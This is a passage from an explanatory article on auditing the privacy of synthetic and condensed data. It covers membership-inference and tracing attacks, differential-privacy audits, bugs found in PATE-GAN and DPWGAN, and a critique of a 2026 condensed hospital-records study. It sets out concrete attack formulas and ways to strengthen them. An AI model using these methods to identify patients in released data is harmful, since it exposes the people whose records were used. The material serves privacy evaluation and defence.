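| PrivBayes in DataSynthesizer, later version | 4 | 4.62 | Probably unprotected preparation steps |
| DPWGAN, competition version | 0.1 | 35.8 | Training time depended on the exact number of records |

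The older version of DataSynthesizer had a true ε of about twice the stated value. Only a strong attack can detect an error of this size, because a weaker one would produce a bound below the stated ε. When the stated ε was 4, the audit still detected the error but underestimated it. When the stated ε was 10, the audit missed the error because there were too few runs to establish a bound that high.

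DPWGAN's developers entered it in a NIST competition, where experts examined the code and the proof but missed a privacy violation. The software stopped training once it had used up its privacy budget. For a stated ε below 0.7, it calculated the stopping point from the exact number of records, so adding one person changed the length of the training. The audit exposed this by setting the batch size to one record. The bound of 35.8 is close to the highest that 1,000 runs of each kind allow, assuming normal noise, so the attack made almost no mistakes.

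An attack on the released rows found this error, while attacks on the model's parameters did not reveal a large violation. Those parameter attacks targeted the network that is trained to recognise real rows, but the error mainly affected the network that produces synthetic ones.

The choice of attack mattered just as much in audits with ordinary data. In 24 experiments, an attack with shadow models found 16 violations, while an attack based on distance to the nearest released row found only seven. In the nine cases that the distance attack missed, its AUROC was close to 0.5, while the shadow-model attack reached at least 0.95. The violations in these experiments came from information copied directly from the real table, such as the list of categories. Researchers had reported this flaw in DataSynthesizer in 2022, and it was still present when Annamalai and colleagues tested the software.

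Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, found even more errors in a single algorithm. PATE-GAN divides the real records into parts and trains a "teacher" network on each. The teachers vote on whether a synthetic row looks real, the algorithm adds noise to the votes, and a "student" network learns from the noisy votes. The generator learns only from the student, never directly from the real data.

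The researchers tested six public implementations, three of them written by some or all of PATE-GAN's inventors. Each had a stated ε of 1, but the audit's lower bound on ε was well above 1 for all six. This was true both on a tiny artificial dataset designed to expose leaks and on real medical data with a real patient as the target. The attacks used only the synthetic rows. With 400 final test runs of each kind, the highest lower bound the audit could have produced was about 4.7.

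The researchers then read the code and found 19 privacy violations and five other errors. Two implementations had no teachers. In another, an indexing error gave every teacher the same part of the data, and in a fourth, every teacher eventually saw all the records. One programmer had used ^ to calculate a power, but in Python that symbol means bitwise XOR.

Some of PATE-GAN's published usefulness also seems to have depended on a leak. The original code takes the exact number of real records in each class as input, but the privacy accounting doesn't include these counts. Models trained on the synthetic data scored about 25% below the published results when the researchers withheld the counts, and supplying them reduced the gap to about 3%.

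The two implementations that followed the published algorithm most closely also leaked, even though an error made them overestimate the ε they had used. An audit can reveal that a guarantee is false without identifying the cause. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause here may be a difference between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and that of the older method it builds on, so the mistake might be in the mathematics.

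The researchers reported the errors to the developers in June 2024. By February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, although two of the affected software libraries each averaged more than 4,500 downloads a month.

### Auditing with a single run

Training thousands of generators is practical for small tables but not for large neural networks. Steinke and colleagues therefore test many canaries at once. The auditor tosses a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, runs the algorithm once, and then guesses which were included, with the option to skip any they are unsure about.

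If δ is 0, each guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), whatever the outcome of the earlier guesses. The number of correct guesses therefore can't systematically exceed the number of heads from a coin with that bias. Suppose 800 of 1,000 guesses are right. A success rate of 80% corresponds to an ε of 1.39, but allowing for luck, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that ε is at least about 1.25.

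The researchers tried this on image classifiers trained with DP-SGD, using an auditor who could see and influence every training step. The bounds were valid but well below the proven values:

| Proven ε | Lower bound from one run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

More canaries do not always close this gap. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, prove that some programs with no privacy at all look almost perfectly safe in such an audit. Their examples translate easily to the clinic:

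- The clinic publishes one complete patient record, picked at random. The auditor learns nothing about the other canaries and is right about half of the time.
- The clinic publishes the entire table with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. The auditor's expected accuracy is 50.5%, because a single run will probably show nothing.
- The clinic publishes only whether the number of patients with a low CD4 count is odd or even. Someone who knows everyone else's value can work out the last one with certainty, but an auditor who has randomised many canaries can't work out any of them.

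Keinan and colleagues call the last problem interference. It matters for any method that combines many people's records. Each condensed row combines records this way, so a single-run audit of a condensed dataset may miss much of what a well-informed attacker could learn. They propose an adaptive version of the audit to reduce the problem.

Other researchers are trying to improve the guesses. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) uses a statistical model to account for records that would get high scores even if they had not been in the training data. It also describes a variant in which the auditor includes one canary from each of several sets and guesses which one was included. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) continue the work on single-run audits.

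*The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, by Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, explains that the same approach works for synthetic data. The auditor adds some of the canaries to the real table, and the attacker guesses from the synthetic rows which canaries were added. Canaries drawn from ordinary records measure the average risk, while canaries from a minority group measure the risk to that group. Attacks were much more successful when the researchers designed the canaries for the particular dataset and generator. They successfully attacked every combination they tried, including many that standard software had classified as safe.

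Often the data has already been released, so it is too late to add canaries. An auditor can instead use real members and holdout records, provided that someone set the holdout records aside at random. If the two groups differ for other reasons, the result needs a correction, which *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) develops. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) also addresses audits of synthetic data that do not depend on a particular generator. But after release an auditor can no longer design the most revealing canaries, and Haney and colleagues succeeded in this situation mainly with attacks that exploited specific behaviour of the generator they were testing.

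## Why a near-chance result is weak evidence of privacy

A privacy audit converts an attack's success into a lower bound on ε. When the attack does no better than guessing, the bound is ε ≥ 0, which holds for every generator. A hospital that reports an AUROC of 0.51 has learned only that one attack failed on the records it tried. But a single attack that reliably beats guessing on a fair random split shows that the release leaks information about its training data.

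A failed attack is some evidence of privacy, but how much depends on how often the attack would have succeeded if there had been a leak. Haney and colleagues point out that a low score could mean either that the generator is safe or that the measurement is poor. Scassola and colleagues' comparison gives a rough idea of how poor a measurement can be. Across 33 combinations of generator and dataset, their own test, ReMIA, detected 24 leaks, while a standard distance measure detected 3. If those 24 leaks are real, the distance measure finds at most one leak in eight.

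Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its release leaks, and its tests never raise false alarms. A clean result from the distance measure should lower that estimate to only about 47%, while one from a test that catches nine leaks in ten would lower it to 9%.

### A leak that distance misses

Suppose a hospital holds records of n = 1,000 patients, each with d = 5,000 measurements, such as the activity of 5,000 genes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the measurements are independent and normally distributed, with a population mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The hospital generates random rows from the same distribution, shifts them all together so that their column averages equal the patients' averages, and publishes them. Condensation by distribution matching does much the same if it uses linear networks and starts from random noise.

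No row is a disguised patient, so the release looks safe. But the averages still contain a thousandth of each patient's record. Let x̄ be the list of released averages and y the candidate's record. An attacker who measures how far the candidate is from the centre of the release calculates

‖y − x̄‖² = ‖y‖² − 2⟨y, x̄⟩ + ‖x̄‖²

The first term measures how unusual the candidate is overall, which has nothing to do with membership, and the last term is the same for every candidate. Nearly all the useful information is in the inner product ⟨y, x̄⟩, which the attacker computes by multiplying each of the candidate's values by the released average for that column and adding the results.

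An attacker who knows the population means, here all 0, can use the inner product alone as the score. For a non-member, y and x̄ are unrelated. Each of the d products averages 0 and has a variance of 1/n, so the score has a mean of 0 and a variance of d/n. For a member, x̄ includes y/n, which adds ‖y‖²/n to the score, or about d/n. The variance stays close to d/n. The gap between a random member and a random non-member therefore has a mean of d/n and a variance of 2d/n, so

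AUROC ≈ Φ( (d/n) / √(2d/n) ) = Φ( √(d/2n) ) = Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

For the distance attack, a member's record has pulled the centre slightly towards itself. A member's squared distance averages d(1 − 1/n) and a non-member's d(1 + 1/n), a gap of 2d/n. But each squared distance has a variance of about 2d, almost all of it from ‖y‖², so

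AUROC ≈ Φ( (2d/n) / √(4d) ) = Φ( √d / n ) = Φ(0.07) ≈ 0.53

| Score | Gap between members and non-members | Standard deviation | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 5 | 2.2 | 0.94 | 46% |
| Squared distance to the centre | 10 | 100 | 0.53 | 1.3% |

With 200 members and 200 non-members, 0.53 is about one standard error above chance, so the evaluator would probably report that the attack failed. Measuring the distance to the nearest released row would do slightly worse, because the random rows add noise. The attacker can strengthen the attack by subtracting the candidate's squared distance to the population mean, which cancels ‖y‖² and leaves only the inner product and a constant.

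Moderate noise does not prevent the attack either. If the hospital adds random error to each average, as large as the average's sampling error, the variance of the scores doubles and the AUROC falls only to Φ(√(d/4n)), or 0.87.

Attacks of this kind have a long history under the name of tracing. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* detected people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA in a sample, about the share that one patient in a thousand has in an average. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, analysed an attack that works even if the publisher distorts the averages. The attacker needs the record of just one other person, z, from the same population, and answers "member" if

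⟨y, x̄⟩ − ⟨z, x̄⟩ > √(8d × ln(1/α))

If the columns are independent, the chance of naming a non-member as a member is at most α, however the publisher produced the averages. Assuming so little about the averages requires d to be on the order of n². With exact averages and a large reference sample, d on the order of n is enough, which agrees with the formula above. *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (2023) uses a version in which the attacker knows the population mean, as in this example.

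Tracing is a more modest goal than recovering people's records, and *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, notes that tracing can work where reconstruction is provably impossible. *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020) uses tracing attacks to prove how much error differential privacy requires. If tracing succeeds against every sufficiently accurate set of averages, no method that produces such averages can be differentially private.

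Most hospital tables have far fewer columns than this example, and correlations between columns reduce the effective number further. With 30 independent columns and 1,000 patients, even the inner product has an AUROC of only 0.55. But if the hospital publishes separate averages for a diagnosis with ten patients, and the attacker knows the typical values for people with that diagnosis, the AUROC is about 0.89.

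### One exposed person among thousands

A strong attack can also appear to fail because the evaluator averages its results over too many people. In an extreme example that Aerni and colleagues call "name and shame", a program checks whether one particular person is in the data and publishes 1 if they are and 0 if they are not. This fully reveals that person's membership and nothing about anyone else. In an ordinary evaluation, an attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by at most one divided by the number of candidates, or 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 candidates. Testing more people therefore makes the program look more private without making the exposed person any safer.

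Ordinary training produces a milder version of this. To measure the risk to each photograph separately, Aerni and colleagues analysed 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified about 4% of members overall, but it identified the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. The 500 most exposed photographs had a combined TPR of 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few. Many of the exposed photographs had wrong labels, such as people labelled "truck", or showed something odd, such as a boat on land.

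Few evaluators can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries designed to be as exposed as the most exposed real photographs. This approach required only 64 models. They tested five defences that lack formal guarantees and compared them with DP-SGD. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. Self-supervised learning appears twice because they tested two versions.

| Training method | Accuracy | Random photographs | Canaries |
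|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP (scrambles confidence scores) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (stops errors from getting too small) | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learns from models that never saw the photograph) | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Data-free distillation (learns from synthetic images) | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
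| DP-SGD, more noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |

Data-free distillation, the defence closest to a synthetic release, had the best result of the five defences on random photographs and nearly the worst on canaries. For HAMP and self-supervised learning, part of the increase on canaries comes from a better attack. For the other three, only the photographs changed between the two columns.

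Even when an evaluator tests vulnerable people, averaging over different datasets can hide their risk. The patient born in Iceland is an outlier if nobody else at the clinic comes from there, but not if ten others do. In the usual membership game, the data holder draws the other 999 records afresh each time, so her result averages over both cases. The hospital will publish only one release, made from one particular set of patients, and her risk in that release may be higher than the average.

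In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) compared the usual test with one that keeps the dataset fixed. In the fixed-dataset test, the evaluator runs the generator many times on the real data and many times with the target's record replaced by another. Apart from that replacement, only the generator's random numbers change between runs. They applied both tests to each of 1,000 US census records and called a record high-risk if the attack's AUROC exceeded 0.8 on the fixed dataset. The usual test rated 94% of the high-risk records as low-risk when the generator was SynthPop, and 73% when it was BayNet.

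The 94% partly reflects the sharp cut-off, since a record that scores 0.81 on one test and 0.79 on the other counts as missed. The two scores typically differed by 0.07, but for 15% of the records they differed by more than 0.1, and the largest difference was 0.26. The usual test is reasonable for comparing generators, but it is poor at identifying which patients a particular release puts at risk.

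Fixing the dataset also lets researchers test an attacker who knows every record except the target's. On 500 of the census records, this knowledge raised the average AUROC from 0.601 to 0.792. When the other records changed from run to run, a similarly well-informed attacker improved only from 0.600 to 0.636. Guépin and colleagues accept that few real attackers would know so much, but an attacker with some of the data might achieve some of the gain.

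### Groups too small to test

An evaluator could respond by testing every group of patients separately, but small groups have too few records. Tapre (2026) calculated how many are needed in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*. Tapre develops a commercial synthetic-data product, and the paper reports that the automatic privacy check he designed did not work.

The check runs each attack at an FPR of 1% and measures the leak as the share of members exposed beyond what chance explains:

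u = (TPR − 0.01) / 0.99

Suppose the publisher tolerates a leak of up to 5%. In a group at that limit, the attack flags each member with probability 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or 5.95%. The chance that it flags nobody among n members is 0.9405ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n is at least 49. In a smaller group, the attack could easily flag nobody even with a leak at the limit.

A group that leaks nothing needs even more members to pass, because the check requires the upper confidence limit on the true positive rate, not just the measured value, to be within the tolerance.

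| Tolerated leak | Members needed to notice a leak at the limit | Members needed for a safe group to pass reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 152 |
| 3% | 74 | 296 |
| 2% | 100 | 566 |

Attribute inference tests need far larger groups, because an attacker can often guess a common value without any leak. In Tapre's data, such guesses were right 38% to 53% of the time. At a tolerance of 5%, the test would need about 5,300 to 9,800 members and as many holdout records, which is more patients with a rare disease than any hospital has.

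Pooling everyone into one test avoids the shortage of records but hides leaks in small groups. If a class makes up 3% of the table and all its records but no others are exposed, the pooled leak is 3%, which passes at a tolerance of 5%. Tapre built such a release from a bank's marketing data. A distance attack recovered all 741 people in the exposed class, yet the pooled distance score passed.

The standard generators that Tapre tested did not show this problem, but a common method of rebalancing data did. The release combined real rows for the majority class with rows for the rare class that the software had interpolated between real people. It exposed about 16% of the rare class and passed the pooled check every time. (The real majority rows must have come from outside the training data, or the pooled leak would have been much larger. The people they belonged to were not in the test at all.)

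Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If a safe release has a 95% chance of passing each of 52 independent tests, it has only a 7% chance of passing them all. All three versions of Tapre's check rejected the leaky releases, but none could approve a release with no connection to the training data. Small groups, a badly chosen usefulness requirement and the number of tests all contributed to this failure. An evaluator cannot tell from a group of 13 patients whether a release protects them, and should not record the result as a pass.

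### The case for relying on tests

Defenders of attack-based tests reasonably reply that a formal guarantee with a large ε rules out almost nothing, and one with a small ε may ruin the data. With an ε of 10, the guarantee permits an attack with an AUROC of 0.99995. When Scassola and colleagues attacked the most unusual census record in releases from PrivBayes with that ε, the AUROC was 0.51. The test is a better guide than the guarantee to what an ordinary attacker could do. The same study found that every generator without a detectable leak produced poor data.

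The proof also protects against an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, but a hospital may be more worried about a curious colleague or an insurer. Zhao and colleagues discuss a related view, that failed attacks are often the most practical evidence available and justify treating synthetic data as less risky than the real records. They accept such evidence as a provisional signal but object when an organisation treats it as conclusive.

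Aerni and colleagues point out that the widely used cipher AES has no proof of security either. But specialists have tried to break AES in public for decades, which is a much stronger test than one evaluator's attacks on a hospital's release.

Results from Aerni and colleagues also suggest that a publisher can benefit from adding noise even without a strong guarantee. They tested DP-SGD, which limits each record's influence and adds noise, but tuned it for accuracy and ignored its guarantee. The version with more noise had an ε above 3,000, and the other an ε above 100 million, so both guarantees were worthless. Yet at about 88% accuracy, the attack identified 2.7% of the canaries with DP-SGD and 28.5% with HAMP, the best of the other defences, which were designed specifically to stop membership attacks.

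This weakens the argument that noise does too much damage, but does not fully refute it. At an ε of 3,000, the evidence for DP-SGD's privacy is that attacks failed, as it is for HAMP, so a stronger attack might change the ranking. The experiment also trained classifiers on only one collection of photographs, so it does not show how much noise a table of patient records could tolerate and still be useful.

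The advantage also disappeared when Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%. At that accuracy, the attack identified 63.2% of the canaries. SELENA was more accurate and leaked less, but it still exposed more than half of the canaries. Aerni and colleagues suggest that a classifier may have to memorise some rare examples to recognise similar ones later. If so, no defence can both give full accuracy and protect the people with the rarest records.

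### Making a failed attack more informative

An evaluator can learn what a test can detect by running it on a release with a known leak. The simplest such positive control is a copy of the real data, which Massoli and Spagnuolo used. But a copy is very easy to recognise. A nearest-row attack would have an AUROC of 1 on a copied release and still miss the shifted averages of the 1,000 patients.

A better control contains a leak of a chosen size. Scassola and colleagues built releases in which a fraction p of the rows were real training records and the rest came from people outside the training data. With as many rows as there are members, the best possible attack recognises a fraction p of the members with certainty and has to guess about the others, so

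AUROC = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = (1 + p) / 2

If a tenth of the records in a control dataset are copies, a good test should score about 0.55. ReMIA's scores stayed close to the expected value. If the evaluator's attack scores 0.50 on that control, its score of 0.50 on the real release is very little evidence of privacy. The control should also resemble the leak the publisher has reason to expect. For condensed data, one control could start from private records and another could shift random rows to the private averages.

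Negative controls show what result a test gives when there is nothing to find. One such control, also used by Massoli and Spagnuolo, is to shuffle the membership labels. This can expose programming errors, but it cannot reveal that members and non-members come from different populations, because shuffling mixes the two groups. Running the attack on a release made from other people's records can reveal that difference. Tapre used such a release and found that his check would reject anything.

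The evaluator should also adapt the attack and the canaries to the method being tested, as Aerni and colleagues did:

- HAMP scrambles a model's confidence scores but leaves its predicted labels intact. An attack that used only the labels, on 18 shifted or mirrored copies of each photograph, found almost three times as many members as the standard attack.
- Self-supervised learning extracts features from photographs without using their labels, so a wrong label does not make a photograph stand out. Images from a different collection worked much better as canaries.
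- SELENA teaches its final model about each photograph using only models that never trained on it. But those models may have trained on a near-copy with a wrong label, and they can pass that label on. Mislabelled canaries had a TPR of 13.8% alone and 52.7% when a near-copy could also be in the data.

The researchers tried and failed to build a better attack on data-free distillation, but they say one may still exist. Haney and colleagues recommend running many attacks because none is always the strongest. They found that an attack's settings often matter a great deal, and they expect a skilled person working by hand to outperform even a good collection of automated attacks.

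The evaluator should fix the rules of the test, including the attack, the group and the threshold, before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can keep changing the rules until the release passes. Tapre changed eight rules after his first version failed, and says the second round therefore confirms nothing. He then froze the third version and ran it once on new splits of the data.

The rules should also require an upper confidence limit on the attack's true positive rate, since "no significant leak" may only mean that the test was small. Suppose an attack with a false positive rate of 1% flags 2 of 200 members, as chance predicts. Its true positive rate could still be as high as 3.1%. Even this limit applies only to the attack the evaluator ran.

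ReMIA checks whether a classifier trained to tell two synthetic releases apart can also tell apart the real records used to generate them. The method makes a reasonably sensitive test practical for a hospital with little spare data, because each of the two generator runs can use half of the hospital's records, or more if the two samples overlap, and the test needs no separate reference data. The evaluator trains the classifier until it has almost memorised the releases, with an AUROC of 99%, and then applies it to the real records that appear in only one sample.

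ReMIA could in principle detect the leak that the distance test missed. If the hospital made two releases by shifting random rows to match the averages of two groups of 1,000 patients, the only systematic difference between the releases would be the direction from one set of averages to the other. A classifier that learned this direction would separate the two groups of real patients with an AUROC of about Φ(√(d/n)), or 0.99. This is higher than 0.94 because each patient's record pulls its own group's averages towards it but not the other group's.

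A real classifier would have to learn the direction from a limited number of rows. ReMIA also does not target the people most at risk. Across all the combinations that Scassola and colleagues could compare, the shadow-model attack on the most unusual record scored on average 16 percentage points higher than ReMIA. ReMIA is therefore a good first test, but a hospital that gets a score near 0.5 should still run a separate attack on its outliers.

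The evaluator also needs to check that the release is useful, since pure noise would pass every test. When Scassola and colleagues trained TabDDPM on 1,000 census records, ReMIA scored 0.503, which is close to chance, but the synthetic data were poor. TabDDPM leaked clearly in Yao and colleagues' tests, which used other data and settings. A near-chance score therefore does not carry over to a better-trained version of the same generator.

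### What publishers are asked to show

Zhao and colleagues propose a minimum standard for research papers. Authors should first say whether they use synthetic data only to reduce exposure or also as evidence of privacy. If they claim privacy, they should state which attacker and inference the claim covers, which risks it leaves out, and what evidence supports it. The evidence can be a differential privacy guarantee with its ε, an attack-based audit, or a report of risk by group.

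This would make claims easier to challenge and requires no new tools, but it sets no minimum strength for the evidence. A paper could satisfy it with one distance attack on random patients, as long as it described the attacker and the limits honestly. Requiring positive controls and results for the most exposed records would make the third condition much harder to meet with a weak test.

European data protection authorities do not accept that synthetic data is automatically anonymous. According to Zhao and colleagues, the authorities want a case-by-case assessment of what someone could still infer, but rarely require attack tests, a description of the assumed attacker or a numerical limit on the risk. A 2024 Utah law instead treats synthetic data as non-personal if it contains no direct identifiers.

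In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board names membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction among the attacks a developer might run as tests, and says that passing such tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. The opinion concerns trained models, but the same reasoning applies to a published table.

In its guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees (SP 800-226), the US standards institute NIST asks evaluators to consider ε together with the unit of privacy, meaning whether the guarantee protects a whole person or only one row. It then asks them to check whether the algorithm, the code and the security around the original data support the stated guarantee. If a hospital publishes an ε without this information, outsiders can't interpret it.

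## One published evaluation examined: condensed hospital records

On 10 March 2026, Thakur and colleagues posted a study of condensed clinical data that offers two kinds of evidence for privacy, a stated ε for the releases and membership and attribute attacks that did little better than chance. They conclude that together these support the safe release of such data. The attack results are weaker evidence than they appear, mainly because a small release can expose only a few people and the scores average over everyone. The ε would be much stronger evidence, but the published argument for it is missing a step.

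### Condensing data for decision trees

Most condensation methods adjust artificial rows by following the gradients of a neural network. Hospitals often use decision trees instead, or Cox regression, which models how a patient's measurements affect the rate at which an event such as death occurs. A tree's prediction changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Thakur and colleagues get around this by changing the inputs slightly and recording how the prediction responds. They tested the method on six datasets:

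| Records | What the model predicts | Type of model |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients in Oxford, Portsmouth and Birmingham (three datasets) | COVID-19 | Trees |
| Blood proteins of volunteers in UK Biobank, a research database | Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer | Trees |
| Health records of UK Biobank volunteers | Time to diabetes | Cox, trees |
| SEER, a US cancer registry | Survival with breast cancer | Cox, trees |

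Some of the conditions are rare. Nganjimi and colleagues, who used data from the same three hospitals, report that 5.3% of patients in Portsmouth had COVID-19, compared with 1.7% in Oxford and 0.8% in Birmingham. The myeloma dataset has 98 cases among about 37,000 training records.

For a yes-or-no prediction, the method works like this:

1. The hospital trains a reference model on the real training records.
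2. It fills artificial rows with random values and labels half of them as cases.
3. At each step, it draws real records from each class, as many as there are artificial rows in that class, and runs the reference model on both.
4. It calculates an error with two parts. The first, ℓ_pred, is large when the reference model disagrees with the artificial rows' labels. The second, ℓ_match, is the gap between the model's average predictions for real and artificial rows, added up over the two classes.
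5. It moves each column of the artificial rows up and down a little to estimate a gradient for every row.
6. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C, adds normally distributed noise and updates the rows.

The total error is ℓ_pred + α × ℓ_match, and the method resets the weight α at every step. The survival version has the same structure but groups patients by survival time instead of class.

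Patients' data influences the artificial rows only through the reference model and the averages of its predictions. The method therefore avoids the largest leak Zhao and Zhang found in condensed photographs, which came from using private records as the starting point.

The condensed data were useful for the intended task. The table gives three of the survival results, with δ set at 0.00001. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs that a model puts in the right order, so 0.5 is chance level. The last column gives the highest AUROC any membership attack could reach if the stated ε is correct.

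| Data and model | Rows per class | C-index, condensed data | C-index, full data | Stated ε | AUROC allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, trees | 1,000 | 0.788 | 0.802 | 1.146 | 0.76 |
| Diabetes, Cox | 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 1.937 | 0.87 |
| Breast cancer, Cox | 500 | 0.732 | 0.729 | 2.920 | 0.95 |

The lowest ε that they report for the diabetes data is 0.560, for trees with 100 rows per class.

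These results rule out the simplest explanation for a failed attack, that the release is pure noise. But the release is useful only for a narrow range of models. On the protein data, logistic regression and support vector machines did much worse with the condensed rows than with real records, probably because the rows preserve little beyond what a decision tree uses.

### Fifteen distances for each patient

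The membership attack tests whether members lie closer to the artificial rows than non-members do. For each real record, it finds the five nearest artificial rows by Euclidean distance (a straight line), Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences in each column) and cosine distance (based on the angle between two records). For each measure, it then calculates the mean, minimum, maximum, standard deviation and range of the five distances, which gives 15 numbers per record.

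A gradient-boosting classifier with 100 small trees learns to use these numbers to separate members, taken from the training set, from non-members, taken from the test set. It trains on 80% of the labelled records and scores the other 20%. Thakur and colleagues repeated this with five random splits and averaged three measures: AUROC, the maximum of TPR − FPR over all thresholds, and TPR at an FPR of 0.1. This FPR is 10%, whereas many recent papers use 0.1%.

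The paper shows the results only as a plot. Its text describes the attacks as near chance on all datasets, with "negligible gains" for membership inference.

The labelled members are the best feature of this test. The classifier is given the true membership status of tens of thousands of people, far more than an outsider is likely to know, and learns directly from the release under attack. If members tended to be slightly closer to the synthetic rows than non-members, or slightly farther away, the classifier would have a good chance of detecting this.

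However, more labels cannot supply information that the 15 distances lack. Three of the 15 are ranges, which are redundant because each is the maximum minus the minimum. More seriously, the classifier does not receive the patient's own values, so it cannot determine whether a distance is small given how unusual the patient is. The attack in *MIA-EPT* gives its classifier the real values, which allows this kind of assessment.

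Distance is also an odd way to test this method for leaks, because the error doesn't depend on how close an artificial row is to a real patient. The row only has to produce the right prediction. If a tree treats all C-reactive protein values above 50 alike, a row's value can end up at 60 or at 300. The tree might therefore have memorised a particular patient even if every artificial row is far from that patient's record.

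A more natural attack would train a new model on the release and check how well it predicts the candidate's diagnosis. The release is meant to reproduce the behaviour of the reference model, which learned directly from members. Chen and colleagues attacked condensed photographs through a model trained on them. Their scores were high, but doubts about their choice of non-members make the scores hard to interpret. The hospital could also attack the reference model, since most of a patient's influence on the release passes through it.

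Thakur and colleagues describe the attacker's knowledge in different ways. In their discussion, they assume a worst case in which the attacker has the entire real dataset. In their description of the attribute attack, the attacker has only the condensed data and does not know the real data's distribution. The second account must be the right one for that attack, because an attacker with the real dataset could look up the hidden value. In the membership attack, the attacker uses the real data to train the classifier but does not use them to rerun the condensation with and without a patient, although an attacker with that much knowledge would do so.

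### A hundred copied patients would look safe

The smallest Portsmouth release has 50 rows per class, or 100 in total, condensed from 38,717 records. Suppose that the hospital had skipped the condensation and published 100 real patients instead. An attack that recognised all of them and guessed about everyone else would have an AUROC of

0.5 + 0.5 × 100/38,717 = 0.5013

On a plot, this would look like chance. The same calculation would apply to the myeloma data if a release exposed all 98 people with the disease and nobody else.

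| What the release exposes | AUROC | Maximum advantage | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5000 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 100 of the 38,717 Portsmouth patients | 0.5013 | 0.0026 | 10.2% |
| All 98 myeloma patients among 37,000 people | 0.5013 | 0.0026 | 10.2% |
| 2,000 of the 38,717 Portsmouth patients | 0.526 | 0.052 | 14.6% |

The last row of the table is for the largest Portsmouth release, which has 1,000 rows per class. Even if every row in that release copied a patient's record, the AUROC would be only 0.526. Carlini and colleagues found the same kind of limit when they reassessed the claim that condensed photographs give "privacy for free".

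Random variation would hide the myeloma leak. Even if a test used a fifth of the members, about 7,400 people, and as many non-members, the AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.005, nearly four times the size of the effect. The maximum advantage would average about 0.010 by chance alone. Averaging over five splits helps a little, but even a test on all 37,000 members and an equal number of non-members would have a standard error of 0.002, which is still larger than the effect.

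A stricter threshold would reveal it, because at an FPR of 0.1% the attack would flag about seven non-members and 27 members, about 20 of whom have myeloma. The evaluators could also have scored the myeloma patients separately, comparing them with myeloma patients outside the training data. With so few cases, that comparison could detect only a large leak, which is the kind that matters most here.

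The study uses no shadow models or canaries either. A myeloma patient would make a good canary, since each such patient makes up about 1% of the class.

### Low R-squared for a value that is nearly a formula

The researchers used the standard attribute attack. They trained a gradient-boosting regression on the condensed rows, scored it by R-squared on real patients, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For Oxford and Portsmouth, the hidden values are C-reactive protein, oxygen saturation, creatinine, eGFR (a measure of kidney function) and the type of device used to deliver oxygen. For the UK Biobank protein data, the hidden values are five proteins linked to disease. The researchers name no hidden values for the other three datasets.

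The results again appear only as a plot. Thakur and colleagues describe the R-squared scores as "uniformly low" and take this as a sign that no one can reconstruct sensitive attributes from the condensed data.

The choice of eGFR suggests another explanation. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and the attacker in this test knows the patient's creatinine, so a regression trained on real records should predict eGFR well. If the same regression fails after training on the condensed rows, the rows have lost one of the strongest relationships in the data. This loss would not be surprising, because the rows start as random values and the method adjusts them only to suit the COVID-19 model.

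The low scores therefore show that the condensed rows are of little use for this kind of prediction, but not whether an individual patient's record detectably affected those rows. To test that, the evaluators would have to compare R-squared for members and holdout patients, but the published description mentions only "real samples", without this split.

Thakur and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits and say that future work should test adaptive attacks, repeated querying and attackers who combine the release with outside information. Several of the same researchers are more cautious in a later paper, Nganjimi and colleagues, which presents a different condensation method that adds no noise. They write that condensed datasets are "not inherently safe to share" and that any practical use needs an explicit privacy assessment.

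### Whose influence does the noise hide?

A valid ε would make most of these objections much less important. The question is whether the published argument establishes the stated values.

DP-SGD shortens each real record's gradient to a length of at most C before summing them, so adding or removing one patient changes the sum by at most C. It then adds noise with standard deviation σ × C to the sum, and the privacy accounting uses σ to calculate an ε.

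Thakur and colleagues shorten gradients too, but they have one gradient for each artificial row:

gᵢ′ = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

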